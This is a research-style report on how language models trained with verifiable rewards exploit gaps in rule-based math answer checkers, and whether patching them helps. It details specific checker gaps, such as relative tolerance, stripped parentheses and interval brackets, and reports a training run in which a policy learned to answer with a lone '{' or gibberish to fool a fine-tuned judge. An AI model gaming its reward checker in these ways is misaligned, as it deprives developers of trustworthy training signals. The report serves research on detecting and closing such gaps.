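# How trained language models exploit rule-based mathematics checkers, and whether fixing the checker ends it

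## How an answer checker rewards a model, and what counts as a late exploit

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, each training problem has a reference answer. The model attempts the problem several times, and a program compares the final answer of each attempt with the reference. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Training then updates the model's weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

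The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning on such models usually took its reward from a second neural network that predicted human preferences. RLVR replaced that network with a short program. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing RLVR and note a widespread assumption that such a reward would be hard to game.

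But if the program mistakenly gives a 1 to some kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common. This may happen only after hundreds of steps in which the model really improved at mathematics. Developers can respond with a patch, a change to the program that closes the known gap. It is an open question whether repeated patching makes the program safe or only postpones the next exploit.

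The policy is the language model in training. An answer checker is a program that extracts the policy's final answer and tests whether it equals the reference answer. Some training runs instead use a second language model, called a judge, to check answers.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical setup from the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers trained on about 49,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem at first and sixteen later. The checker graded only the answer that followed the model's reasoning, regardless of format or length. It took about 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 responses, against roughly 552 seconds for the same number of programming answers, and this speed is a good part of why people like answer checkers. But nobody examines the reasoning, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number earns a 1, and most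 of this research counts such a response as correct.

### One answer on its way through the checker

Suppose the problem is to find the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The reference answer is 1/2, and one response ends with \boxed{0.5}. Prompts commonly include an instruction for the policy to put its final answer inside \boxed{}, a command in LaTeX, the language used to typeset mathematics.

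Many RLVR projects use Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source answer checker. According to its documentation, the program first searches the response with a list of text patterns, ordered from the most specific answer formats to the loosest. If a pattern matches several times, the program starts with the last match. It keeps the first match it can turn into a mathematical expression, which for the coin problem is the text 0.5.

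Next, the program normalises the answer by stripping units, spacing and purely typographic commands. It can also repair common slips, such as changing frac13 to 1/3, though 0.5 needs no repair. A parser then converts the text into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.

Finally, the program compares the result with the reference. The strings "0.5" and "1/2" differ, but their numerical values agree within the set precision, so the response receives a reward of 1. If the numerical comparison had been inconclusive, the program could have subtracted one expression from the other and simplified the difference to check whether it was zero. Unlike the text and numerical comparisons, this symbolic test can match $(x-1)^2$ with $x^2-2x+1$.

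A checker that stopped at the text comparison would have given this response a 0. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) lists this same pair among real model outputs, where a text-based checker rejected it and Math-Verify accepted it. On one fixed set of outputs from Qwen3-8B, moving from text comparison to symbolic comparison raised measured accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 78% to 96%. The later stages are useful because they treat more pairs of expressions as equal, but each extra pair is a chance for a wrong answer to pass.

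A checker can go wrong at extraction by picking up a string that the response never offered as its answer. Hugging Face advises against combining the mode that looks for multiple-choice letters with the other modes, because it will often find a stray A, B, C or D in the text. The checker could then mark a response correct because of a letter in its reasoning, even though the response settled on the wrong option.

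Normalisation deliberately discards information. Once the program deletes the units, "10 cm" becomes 10 and could match a reference of 10 metres. Repairing broken LaTeX carries a similar risk. The documentation recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators when the verdict is used as a training reward, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX.

Parsers also lose information by accident. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) says that in preliminary tests of several checkers, the one from the Qwen2.5 project dropped the exponent from \boxed{a^2}. If a parser returns $a$ for both $a$ and $a^2$, no later comparison can distinguish them. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an older evaluation program that read the equation $2x+4y+z-19=0$ as the number 0. If the reference went through the same parser, presumably any equation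 of that form would have matched any other. That program scored finished models on a public leaderboard and was not used to train them.

Errors at the comparison stage usually come from tolerance. Some tolerance is deliberate. Math-Verify, for example, accepts 0.333333 for 1/3. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that compares answers first as exact text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then by symbolic equality. Because the tolerance scales with the answer, 10,001 passes for 10,000. When it returned a verdict, this checker accepted every off-by-one error if the reference answer was 10,000 or more and none if it was smaller. The other three configurations tested, two of them versions of Math-Verify, rejected all of these errors.

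Developers sometimes anticipate an exploit and block it. If a problem asks for the solution of an inequality and the reference is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify by default rejects the equivalent response $1<x<2$, even though it is correct. Hugging Face explains that a model could otherwise collect the reward by copying the inequality from the question without solving it.

### What one false positive does to the policy

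A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Rule-based checkers produce far more false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that over 99% of the answers that three common checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. False positives can still matter, despite being rare, because of the arithmetic of training.

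Most of the runs in this literature use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks, attributes the method to the earlier DeepSeekMath project. GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same problem. Write $m$ for the average reward in the group and $s$ for the standard deviation of the rewards. A response with reward $r$ then gets the advantage

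$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

In a group of eight where every response is wrong and the checker accepts one, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125. The accepted response is 0.875 above the mean and each of the others is 0.125 below it. The squared deviations sum to 0.875, and dividing by seven, as in the sample formula, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.354. The accepted response therefore gets an advantage of 0.875/0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected one gets about −0.35. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the advantage estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation, and dividing by eight instead gives 2.65 and −0.38. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use the sample formula and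 write the advantage of a passing response in a group of eight as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where $q$ is the share of the group that passes. With $q=1/8$ this is also 2.47.

When the checker wrongly accepts one response, training therefore pushes the model toward that response about seven times as strongly as it pushes the model away from any single rejected one. The push applies to the whole text because Chen and colleagues, among others, give every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. Training thus makes the feature that got the answer past the checker more likely, along with the rest of the response.

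The formula does not account for the answer being wrong. If the group also contains a correct response and the checker accepts it, both get an advantage of 1.62. If the correct response uses a notation that the checker rejects, it gets −0.35 while the wrong one still gets 2.47. How many other responses pass depends on how hard the problem is, which affects timing. If all eight responses pass, every advantage is zero, so a group of accepted wrong answers does not push the model back towards correct ones.

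Gupta and Joshi draw on an idealised analysis showing that GRPO raises the policy's success rate. The analysis holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so they conclude that "success" just means whatever the checker accepts.

### Errors a policy can learn, and errors it can't

A single push of 2.47 does little by itself. It matters more if the next false positive pushes in the same direction, which depends on the kind of error the checker makes.

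*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a checker flips a coin for each wrong answer. Systematic error also depends on other features of the problem or the response. For example, the checker might accept a wrong answer because it is close to the reference or because the response contains a certain word.

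Suppose a checker accepts every correct response and a random 20% of wrong ones. A correct response then earns 1, and a wrong response earns 0.2 on average, whether its answer is off by one or its answer box is empty. The wrong responses that get rewarded vary from group to group, so training doesn't consistently reinforce any one kind of error. Correct responses still earn more on average than wrong ones, by 0.8 instead of the 1 they would with a perfect checker. In general, the difference is $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that it rejects. As long as the difference is positive, training should go in the right direction, only more slowly.

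Now suppose the checker accepts every empty box and rejects all other wrong answers, and that empty boxes make up 20% of the wrong responses. The false-positive rate starts the same as before, but an empty box now earns 1 every time, as much as a correct answer, and takes no mathematics to produce. Each reward makes the model more likely to leave the box empty again, so the false-positive rate climbs as empty boxes become a larger share of the wrong responses. With random noise, that rate stays fixed for the whole run. Egashira and colleagues make the same contrast, noting that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but has nothing to learn from random ones.

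Experiments mostly support this. In one run reported by Gupta and Joshi, the policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But in the same study, a policy from a different model family, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts at worst slow learning.

A policy also can't use every systematic error. If the answer key lists 12 where the correct answer is 15, the checker will accept 12 every time, but only on that problem, so the policy learns no trick it can use on others. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the checker and the policy. A gap is a kind of wrong response that a checker reliably accepts, whether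 or not any policy has used it. It becomes an exploit once a policy has learned to use it for reward.

### What it takes to show a late exploit

The checker's score, called the training reward, rises whether the policy learns mathematics or learns an exploit. Telling the two apart requires a second score for the same responses from a more trustworthy grader, called the true reward. An exploit is late if it becomes common only after the training reward and the true reward have risen together for a substantial part of the run. An exploit that becomes common within the first few dozen steps isn't late, though it may do just as much damage.

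To establish a late exploit, a case has to identify the checker, give a curve or a date for the onset, and include an independent grader's finding that the rewarded responses were wrong. If the checker is unknown, we can't tell what the gap was or whether a patch closed it. If the onset is missing, we can only guess that the exploit came late. Without the grader's finding, a sudden jump in reward might be real progress.

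A run by Huang and colleagues meets the standard. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using Math-Verify to check each response and a small fine-tuned judge to recheck whatever Math-Verify rejected. At every checkpoint, they also had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the model's responses to 1,000 sampled training problems. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score until about iteration 450, then jumped above it, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run. The model had learned to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The flaw was unintentional, but it was in the judge, so the run is good evidence that exploits can arrive late and weak evidence about rule-based checkers.

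The grader, GPT-4o, is fairly trustworthy in this case. On 1,000 examples, it agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But a language model used as a grader may share the judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge that was meant to expose them. This is less of a concern when the exploit is as plain as a lone bracket, which any reader can see is not an answer.

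The start of an exploit also needs a rule, because people could otherwise date the same curve differently. Lyu and colleagues use an explicit one in their experiments with judges. Every ten steps, their policy answers 100 held-out problems twice. They measure the share of outputs that fit a given pattern and that the judge accepts but a hidden rule-based checker marks wrong. The exploit begins at the first of two consecutive evaluations in which this share is at least five percentage points above its starting value. The hidden checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers without a box. Whether the exploit counts as late also depends on how the true reward had changed up to then.

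Much of the published evidence doesn't meet this standard, often because it comes from work with a different aim. Xin, for example, altered reference answers in ways certain to change their meaning, such as adding 1, so that every acceptance was a proven false positive, but didn't train a policy. Such tests can show that a gap exists, but not that a policy would find it. The untuned version of the judge in the GPT-4o experiment accepted bare symbols in 23.6% of Huang and colleagues' tests, yet the policy they trained with it showed no sign of an exploit. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the gap.

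A planted loophole is a gap that researchers put into a checker on purpose. Egashira and colleagues added rules to an exact arithmetic checker, such as accepting any output that contains a chosen word. Because they still had the exact checker, they knew the true reward at every step, which is rarely possible with a natural gap. The setup is less realistic, however, because they chose the trigger themselves.

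Some experiments fall in between. The judges that Lyu and colleagues studied had natural gaps, but their small policy almost never produced the patterns that would exploit them, so they first fine-tuned it on examples containing those patterns. The onset dates from those runs are therefore for a policy that had already learned the patterns.

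## Gaps found by testing answer checkers: malformed LaTeX, number tolerance and multiple answers

Anyone can look for a gap in a checker by giving it a wrong answer and seeing whether the checker accepts it, though showing that a model exploits the gap takes a training run. Much of what researchers know about rule-based mathematics checkers comes from such tests or from reading the source code. The gaps in this section are all natural and all in rule-based checkers, and nobody has reported a policy exploiting any of them in training.

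### Xin's audit of four checkers

Testing a checker normally requires someone to decide whether two answers are equal, which is slow and open to dispute. Xin's September 2026 audit avoided this by using rewriting rules to build every test answer from the reference answer. Some rules can't change the value, such as adding a full stop or replacing \frac with \dfrac, which prints the same fraction larger, so any rejection is a false negative. Other rules always change the value, so any acceptance is a false positive. Whether a checker should accept an added unit or box depends on what its developers designed it to handle, so Xin reported those results without counting them as errors.

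The audit applied 43 rules to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 of these answers came from the datasets GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the dataset answers. The four checkers were Math-Verify 0.9.0 in two configurations, a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the three-stage cascade that accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Together they produced 307,420 verdicts.

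| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that got a verdict | Off-by-one errors accepted, reference below 10,000 | Off-by-one errors accepted, reference 10,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math text normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

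Most of the rejections were over trivial formatting differences. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, which accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a new line. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it parsed. Its failures came from crashes, and it failed to return a verdict on any of the sets.

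These percentages are not error rates for a real training run, since models don't produce the variants equally often. Xin describes LaTeX extraction as Math-Verify's default, but Hugging Face documents a default that uses both LaTeX and plain-expression extraction, so neither row shows quite what a developer would get without changing the settings. Still, the general pattern matches tests on real outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

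People have mostly looked for false negatives. Hugging Face promotes Math-Verify with a comparison on the MATH dataset, in which Math-Verify gives a score of 0.1328 and an older evaluation program gives 0.0802. The higher score alone can't show whether the extra answers it counts are correct. Even Xin's audit reports acceptance rates for only one kind of value-changing edit, the off-by-one error. The other false positives below come mostly from reading code and documentation.

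### A tolerance that grows with the answer

Xin's cascade accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ if

$$|a-r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|$$

For a reference of 10,000, the right-hand side is 1, so 10,001 passes. For a reference of 5,000, it is 0.5, so 5,001 fails. In general, an error of size $k$ passes once the reference reaches $10{,}000k$, so an answer can be off by 100 if the reference is a million.

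The results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade judged 1,287 off-by-one answers and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the others. The overall acceptance rate, 16.0%, therefore depends mainly on how many large answers were in the sample. A developer who saw only that figure might mistake the errors for noise spread over all problems, rather than a gap confined to problems with large answers.

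The same relative tolerance, 0.0001, is in a grader that the open-source AI group inclusionAI distributes for evaluating models with AReaL, its reinforcement learning system. According to a comment in the code, the tolerance significantly affects results for one dataset of large-number problems. Just below the comment is a disabled, stricter test that would have rounded the response and required a near-exact match when the reference answer was a whole number.

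Switching that test back on would mostly close the gap. But the disabled line keeps the default relative tolerance of Python's function for comparing numbers, which is one part in a billion. Off-by-one errors would therefore still pass when the reference answer is a billion or more, though this hardly matters for school mathematics.

The AReaL grader also accepts answers that are wrong by a factor of 100. It compares the response with the reference, the reference divided by 100 and the reference multiplied by 100, so that a percentage can match a decimal. If the reference is 50, both 0.5 and 5,000 pass, even when the problem has nothing to do with percentages. The two extra comparisons are on by default, but the function has an option to turn them off.

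Fixed rounding avoids the problem with large numbers but may cause a checker to accept wrong answers when the numbers are small. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, has a default float rounding of 6. If that means six decimal places, 0.0000001 and 0.0000002 would both round to zero and match. Developers can change the setting, and few mathematics problems have answers that small.

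A policy could exploit the relative tolerance by approximating, though random guessing wouldn't help because the answer must still be within 0.01% of the correct one. If a problem asks for $2^{20}$, which is 1,048,576, the policy can answer 1,048,600 and pass, as it could with any of 208 wrong whole numbers. Every response to the same problem can exploit this, because the tolerance depends only on the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a related correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight responses to one problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

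A policy trained on many such problems might learn to round large answers instead of calculating them exactly. Researchers have planted tolerance loopholes to study this effect, but nobody has reported it with a tolerance that wasn't planted. A dataset with only small whole-number answers would never expose the gap.

### LaTeX that turns into a different expression

A checker has to match equivalent answers written in different ways. To help with this, AReaL's grader removes all braces and parentheses from both answers before one of its text comparisons. This lets (3) match 3, but parentheses often affect what an expression means. The response $-(x-3)$ equals $-x+3$, but the grader turns it into $-x-3$ and accepts it when the reference answer is $-x-3$.

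Fractions can fail in the same way. Once the braces are removed, \frac{123}{5} and \frac{12}{35} both become \frac1235, so the code accepts 24.6 for an answer of about 0.34. The file contains no fix for either case. A policy would find the fraction gap hard to use because it needs the right digits in the right order. It would find the parenthesis gap by accident far more often, since misplacing a parenthesis is an ordinary algebra slip, but the wrong answer passes only if its text matches the reference once the parentheses are removed.

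Math-Verify creates a different risk by repairing malformed LaTeX. Reading frac13 as 1/3 is reasonable, but frac123 could mean 1/23 or 12/3, and LaTeX's own rule for \frac123 gives 1/2 times 3. Whichever reading the program uses, it may credit a response with an expression that the response did not clearly give.

For training rewards, Hugging Face recommends switching off this repair, the splitting of equations (which turns $x=1$ into 1), and an option called "nits", which apparently makes minor fixes to spaces and dots. This leaves fewer ways for false positives to occur, but it probably leads to more rejections over stray punctuation, which was already the largest problem in Xin's audit.

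Configuration may also explain a conflict in the published results. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) includes an example from MATH-500 in which Math-Verify rejected \dfrac{1}{4} when the correct answer was written as \frac{1}{4}. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted all 4,146 rewrites of this kind, while the plain-expression configuration, which isn't meant for LaTeX, rejected 93.8% of them. The MATH-500 example doesn't include a version number, so a bug that Hugging Face has since fixed could also have caused the rejection. The same study argues that rules for individual cases can never cover every format a model might use.

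### Sets, intervals and inequalities

AReaL's grader treats the interval (1, 2), which excludes its endpoints, and [1, 2], which includes them, as the same answer. It strips the first and last characters of both answers, splits the rest at the commas and compares the parts in order. Examples at the end of the file suggest that the developers chose this method so that (0.6, 2.6667] would match the same interval written with fractions. Comparing the brackets as well would close the gap.

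This gap seems easier to exploit than the number tolerance. A policy that always wrote square brackets would get the reward without working out whether an endpoint belongs to the solution. It would still have to find the endpoints, though, so the skill it lacked would be a small one.

Math-Verify's default protection against inequalities copied from the question works only if the caller passes the reference answer first and the response second. Hugging Face warns that the order matters.

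TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library, passes the two arguments in reverse order, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* shows. Under its documented rules, Math-Verify would then accept a copied inequality when the reference is an interval, provided both answers parse as intended. Parsing may often fail, because TorchRL first removes the reference from its box, and Math-Verify reads LaTeX only inside a box or another marked environment. The reversed order can also cause a false negative. When the reference is 101, Math-Verify normally accepts a response that reaches 101 through a chain of equalities, but it doesn't when the arguments are reversed. Correcting the order would fix both the false positive and the false negative.

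*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that Math-Verify accepts wrong answers of these more complicated types. The researchers collected model answers to problems that call for equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They sampled 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and OpenAI's o3 model rejected, and 100 that Math-Verify rejected and o3 accepted. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the two agreed.

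Math-Verify's precision on this set was 5.38% and its recall 6.67%. With 75 equivalent pairs in the set, those figures imply that it accepted 93 answers, of which 88 were wrong. The researchers deliberately picked cases in dispute, so this isn't a false-positive rate, but it does show that the errors occur on real model outputs as well as constructed ones. The paper's worked examples are all false negatives, so it isn't clear what the 88 wrong answers looked like or whether they shared a pattern that a policy could learn.

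Aggarwal and colleagues also used Math-Verify as the reward when training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 250,000 problems with answers of these types. The model's average score over several benchmarks rose from 13.31 to 16.30. With a strong language model as the judge instead, it rose to 31.80. Training with Math-Verify lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition with numerical answers, from 12.5 to 5.52.

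An exploit could produce results like these, but so could a checker that rejects most correct answers that are matrices or piecewise functions. The researchers report no exploit and suspect the judge was better at recognising equivalent answers. On a dataset of mostly numerical answers, the two rewards led to similar averages, 28.67 and 30.45, so the checker's weakness seems to be in handling complicated answer types.

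### Several answers in one response

A response can contain two boxes, or one box with several candidate answers, and checkers differ on which answer counts. Math-Verify starts with the last match but moves to an earlier one if the last doesn't parse. If the reference is 12, a response might box 12 as an intermediate result and then box a final answer in LaTeX too malformed to parse. Under its documented procedure, Math-Verify would go back to the 12 and accept it. TorchRL takes the text inside the first pair of answer tags, so a later correction has no effect.

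One fix is to reject such responses. Meta did this when it trained its Code World Model (CWM), a language model for programming that was also trained on mathematics. Any mathematics response that did not contain exactly one box counted as wrong. NVIDIA's training library NeMo RL also has a strict box check, but it is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*.

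Listing several candidate answers often gains a model nothing. When the reference is a letter from A to E, AReaL's grader searches the response for such letters and keeps the last one. The response "A, B, C" therefore passes when the reference is C, which is a false positive, but fails when it is A or B, so the model would have scored the same by answering C alone. Listing candidates helps only if the checker compares several of them with the reference and accepts any match.

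Commas cause a different kind of error. AReaL's grader deletes them before comparing numbers, so that 1,000 matches 1000. If a problem has the solutions 1 and 2 and the reference is "1,2", the grader turns it into 12. It then accepts the wrong answer 12 and rejects the correct answer "2,1", which becomes 21. TorchRL also deletes commas, but only in the text comparison it uses when Math-Verify is missing or raises an error.

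Math-Verify's own LaTeX parser, *latex2sympy2_extended*, has to make a similar choice. According to its documentation, it supports commas inside numbers only when the number stands alone, such as 1,233. Presumably a response that gives the two solutions 1 and 233 as "1,233" would match a reference of 1233. Requiring set braces or separate boxes would remove the ambiguity, but a policy has little to gain from exploiting it, since the combined digits have to match the reference.

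TorchRL also deliberately gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.1 if it is inside the right tags. The program still records the answer as wrong, so this isn't a false positive, but under GRPO the small reward can have a large effect. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and only one has the tags, that one gets 0.1 and the other seven get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scale, so the tagged response gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if its reward were 1. The effect disappears once every response has the tags.

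### Time-outs and crashes

Symbolic comparison can take a very long time. An answer such as $9^{9^{9^9}}$ is short, but a program may never finish evaluating it. AReaL's grader has an optional limit of one second, after which it stops the comparison and returns "not equal". Xin allowed five seconds per check, and CAMEL-AI's wrapper allows 30 by default.

Counting a time-out as a rejection can't reward a wrong answer, but it can deny a correct answer its reward, and the verdict may then depend on how busy the machine is. A fallback can reward wrong answers, because a cruder checker judges any response that makes the main checker fail. In TorchRL, any error that Math-Verify doesn't handle itself leads to the comparison that deletes commas, so a wrong "1,2" could pass for 12. This exploit is unlikely, because a policy would have to trigger the error and also produce text that matches the reference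 after the deletions. Developers could close the gap by rejecting the response whenever the main checker fails.

Crashes can also make a checker look safer than it is. A checker that crashes on every set never accepts a wrong one, so a careless test would report a false-positive rate of zero. Xin therefore calculated error rates only from the verdicts a checker returned, and marked a category as not applicable if there were none.

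### Accepting an answer when either of two checkers does

An obvious remedy for so many false negatives is to add a second checker. Meta did this for CWM, counting a mathematics answer as correct if either Math-Verify or Meta's own checker accepted it. Meta's checker builds a growing set of equivalent expressions for both the response and the reference by normalising the text, evaluating numbers and simplifying symbols. If the two sets ever share an expression, the answers match.

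Xin's figures show how much such a rule can recover. On the same 31,266 equivalent answers, Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected 20.1%. The text normaliser rejected 13.0%, counting the types of answer it doesn't claim to handle. The two disagreed on 31.4% of the pairs. The share that both rejected is therefore

$$\frac{20.1 + 13.0 - 31.4}{2} \approx 0.9\%$$

so accepting an answer when either one does would let through about 99% of the correct answers. The gain is this large because the two programs fail on different things. Adding the cascade to the text normaliser would recover much less, since those two disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs that both could judge.

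The same rule also combines the programs' false positives, because a wrong answer has to pass only one of them. If Math-Verify rejects 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000 but the cascade accepts it, the combination accepts it and the policy gets the reward. Meta's own checker has this property internally too, because one faulty transformation on either side can create a match.

The rule also makes patching harder, because developers have to close a shared gap in both checkers. Requiring both checkers to accept would block every false positive that they don't share, but it would also reject any correct answer that either one rejects.

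Meta has not reported that CWM exploited its mathematics checker. However, the run in which Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer with a single bracket also used a judge to recheck whatever Math-Verify rejected, and the judge's weakness was enough to corrupt the reward.

### Why library versions matter

A checker's verdict also depends on software that its developers didn't write. Chen and colleagues built the answer checker for AceReason-Nemotron on SymPy 1.12 and version 4.11.1 of the Python runtime for ANTLR, which generates parsers from a grammar. They fixed both versions and call this exact configuration crucial for judging symbolic equality accurately. Xin fixed the ANTLR runtime at 4.13.2 for the same reason, noting that behaviour differs between runtimes. Math-Verify supports three ANTLR runtimes, and Hugging Face advises users to always specify one.

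A mismatch may go unnoticed because AReaL's grader suppresses parser errors. It tries three parsers in turn, two for LaTeX and one for plain expressions, and keeps the answer as plain text if all three fail. After an incompatible update, training would continue without a warning, but the grader would have lost most of its ability to recognise equivalent expressions. The training reward would drop, which could easily look like a problem with the policy.

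Hugging Face released 17 versions of Math-Verify between January 2025 and January 2026, 15 of them in the first six weeks, so the name alone doesn't identify the program that graded a run. The version number isn't enough either, since the two configurations in Xin's audit used the same version and disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers. Xin recommends that researchers report the checker, its version, the extraction settings and the runtime.

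Some checkers contain copied code, so fixing a gap in one copy doesn't fix it in the others. The header of AReaL's grader, for example, credits the original MATH release and four other projects, including OpenAI's PRM800K and DeepSeek-Math. Pinning a run to one version of a checker keeps the checker stable, but also keeps any gaps that later versions have closed.

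## Math-Verify as the reward, watched by a second grader

Wrong answers that get past a checker in a test matter for training only if a policy learns to produce them. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (later revised as *From Accuracy to Robustness*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this by training on Math-Verify's verdicts while a second grader rescored the policy's answers throughout training. They planted no loopholes. In all three runs where they paired Math-Verify with a judge they had fine-tuned, the policy exploited the judge, but they found no exploit of Math-Verify. This is the most direct evidence available, though it comes from only a few runs.

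### The setup

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, on DeepScaleR, a dataset of mathematics problems drawn largely from competitions. Each iteration used 1,024 problems with eight responses each, or 8,192 in total. They removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so little in the training objective discouraged strange outputs. A run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs.

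In one run, Math-Verify alone determined the reward. In the others, a judge could also accept answers that Math-Verify had rejected. One of these judges was an off-the-shelf model. Another was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples, keeping only those whose verdict matched GPT-4o's.

The second score came from GPT-4o, which regraded answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Benchmark scores would have been a poor substitute because they can rise even when the reward is meaningless. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

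### What the tests before training showed

Before training, Huang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's on responses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. On three of the four mathematics datasets, Math-Verify's precision was above 99% and its recall was about 94% to 95%. On the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1, its precision was 98.8% and its recall was 88%. A simpler checker from the training library VERL, which mostly compares text, had the lowest recall of any checker, 78% on Skywork-OR1.

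Math-Verify's precision on DeepScaleR was 99.5%, so about one in 200 of the answers it accepted was wrong according to GPT-4o's labels, though some of those labels may be mistaken. If the same rate held in training and Math-Verify accepted half of the responses, roughly 20 wrong answers would be rewarded in every iteration. That would be enough to start an exploit, but only if the wrong answers had something in common that the policy could reproduce.

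The same tests showed little sign of trouble with the fine-tuned judge. Combined with Math-Verify, it had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3% on DeepScaleR, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning appeared to trade a little precision for slightly higher recall.

### Where the two rewards parted

The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score for the whole run, both with Math-Verify alone and with the off-the-shelf judge. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward and GPT-4o's score diverged after about 450 iterations, when the policy had produced about 3.7 million responses.

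Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Skywork-OR1 and on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of general science questions. They used an existing judge, general-verifier, as the alternative to their own.

| Training data | Score with Math-Verify alone | Score with an unexploited judge added | Score with the fine-tuned judge added | Rewards parted with the fine-tuned judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
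| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | about iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | about step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about step 200 |

The scores for the two mathematics datasets are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained policy scored 41.0. The scores for WebInstruct-Verified are on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the untrained policy scored 36.4. Accuracy on the benchmarks had collapsed by the end of the run with the fine-tuned judge, but the top row doesn't show this because its 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint.

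The first two columns of scores suggest how much Math-Verify's errors lowered performance. Adding a judge that recovered some of the rejected correct answers raised scores by 2.3 points on DeepScaleR, 1.9 on Skywork-OR1 and 3.6 on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify's recall was only 47%. The policy trained on Math-Verify alone therefore seems to have missed rewards for some correct answers, and there is no sign that it received undeserved rewards.

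### How a lone bracket fooled the judge

Huang and colleagues give an example of each pattern that fooled the fine-tuned judge, the lone bracket and the gibberish. In the bracket example, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered "{". The judge's prompt included the reference, and the judge seems to have used it to complete the answer. It treated "{" as the set {0.3}, equated a one-element set with its element, and accepted the answer.

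With the random string, the judge produced no reasoning. It copied the string into its opening sentence, stopped, and marked it equivalent to the reference, 2039191. Math-Verify is immune to both failures because it has to convert an answer into a mathematical object before comparing it with the reference, and neither answer yields one.

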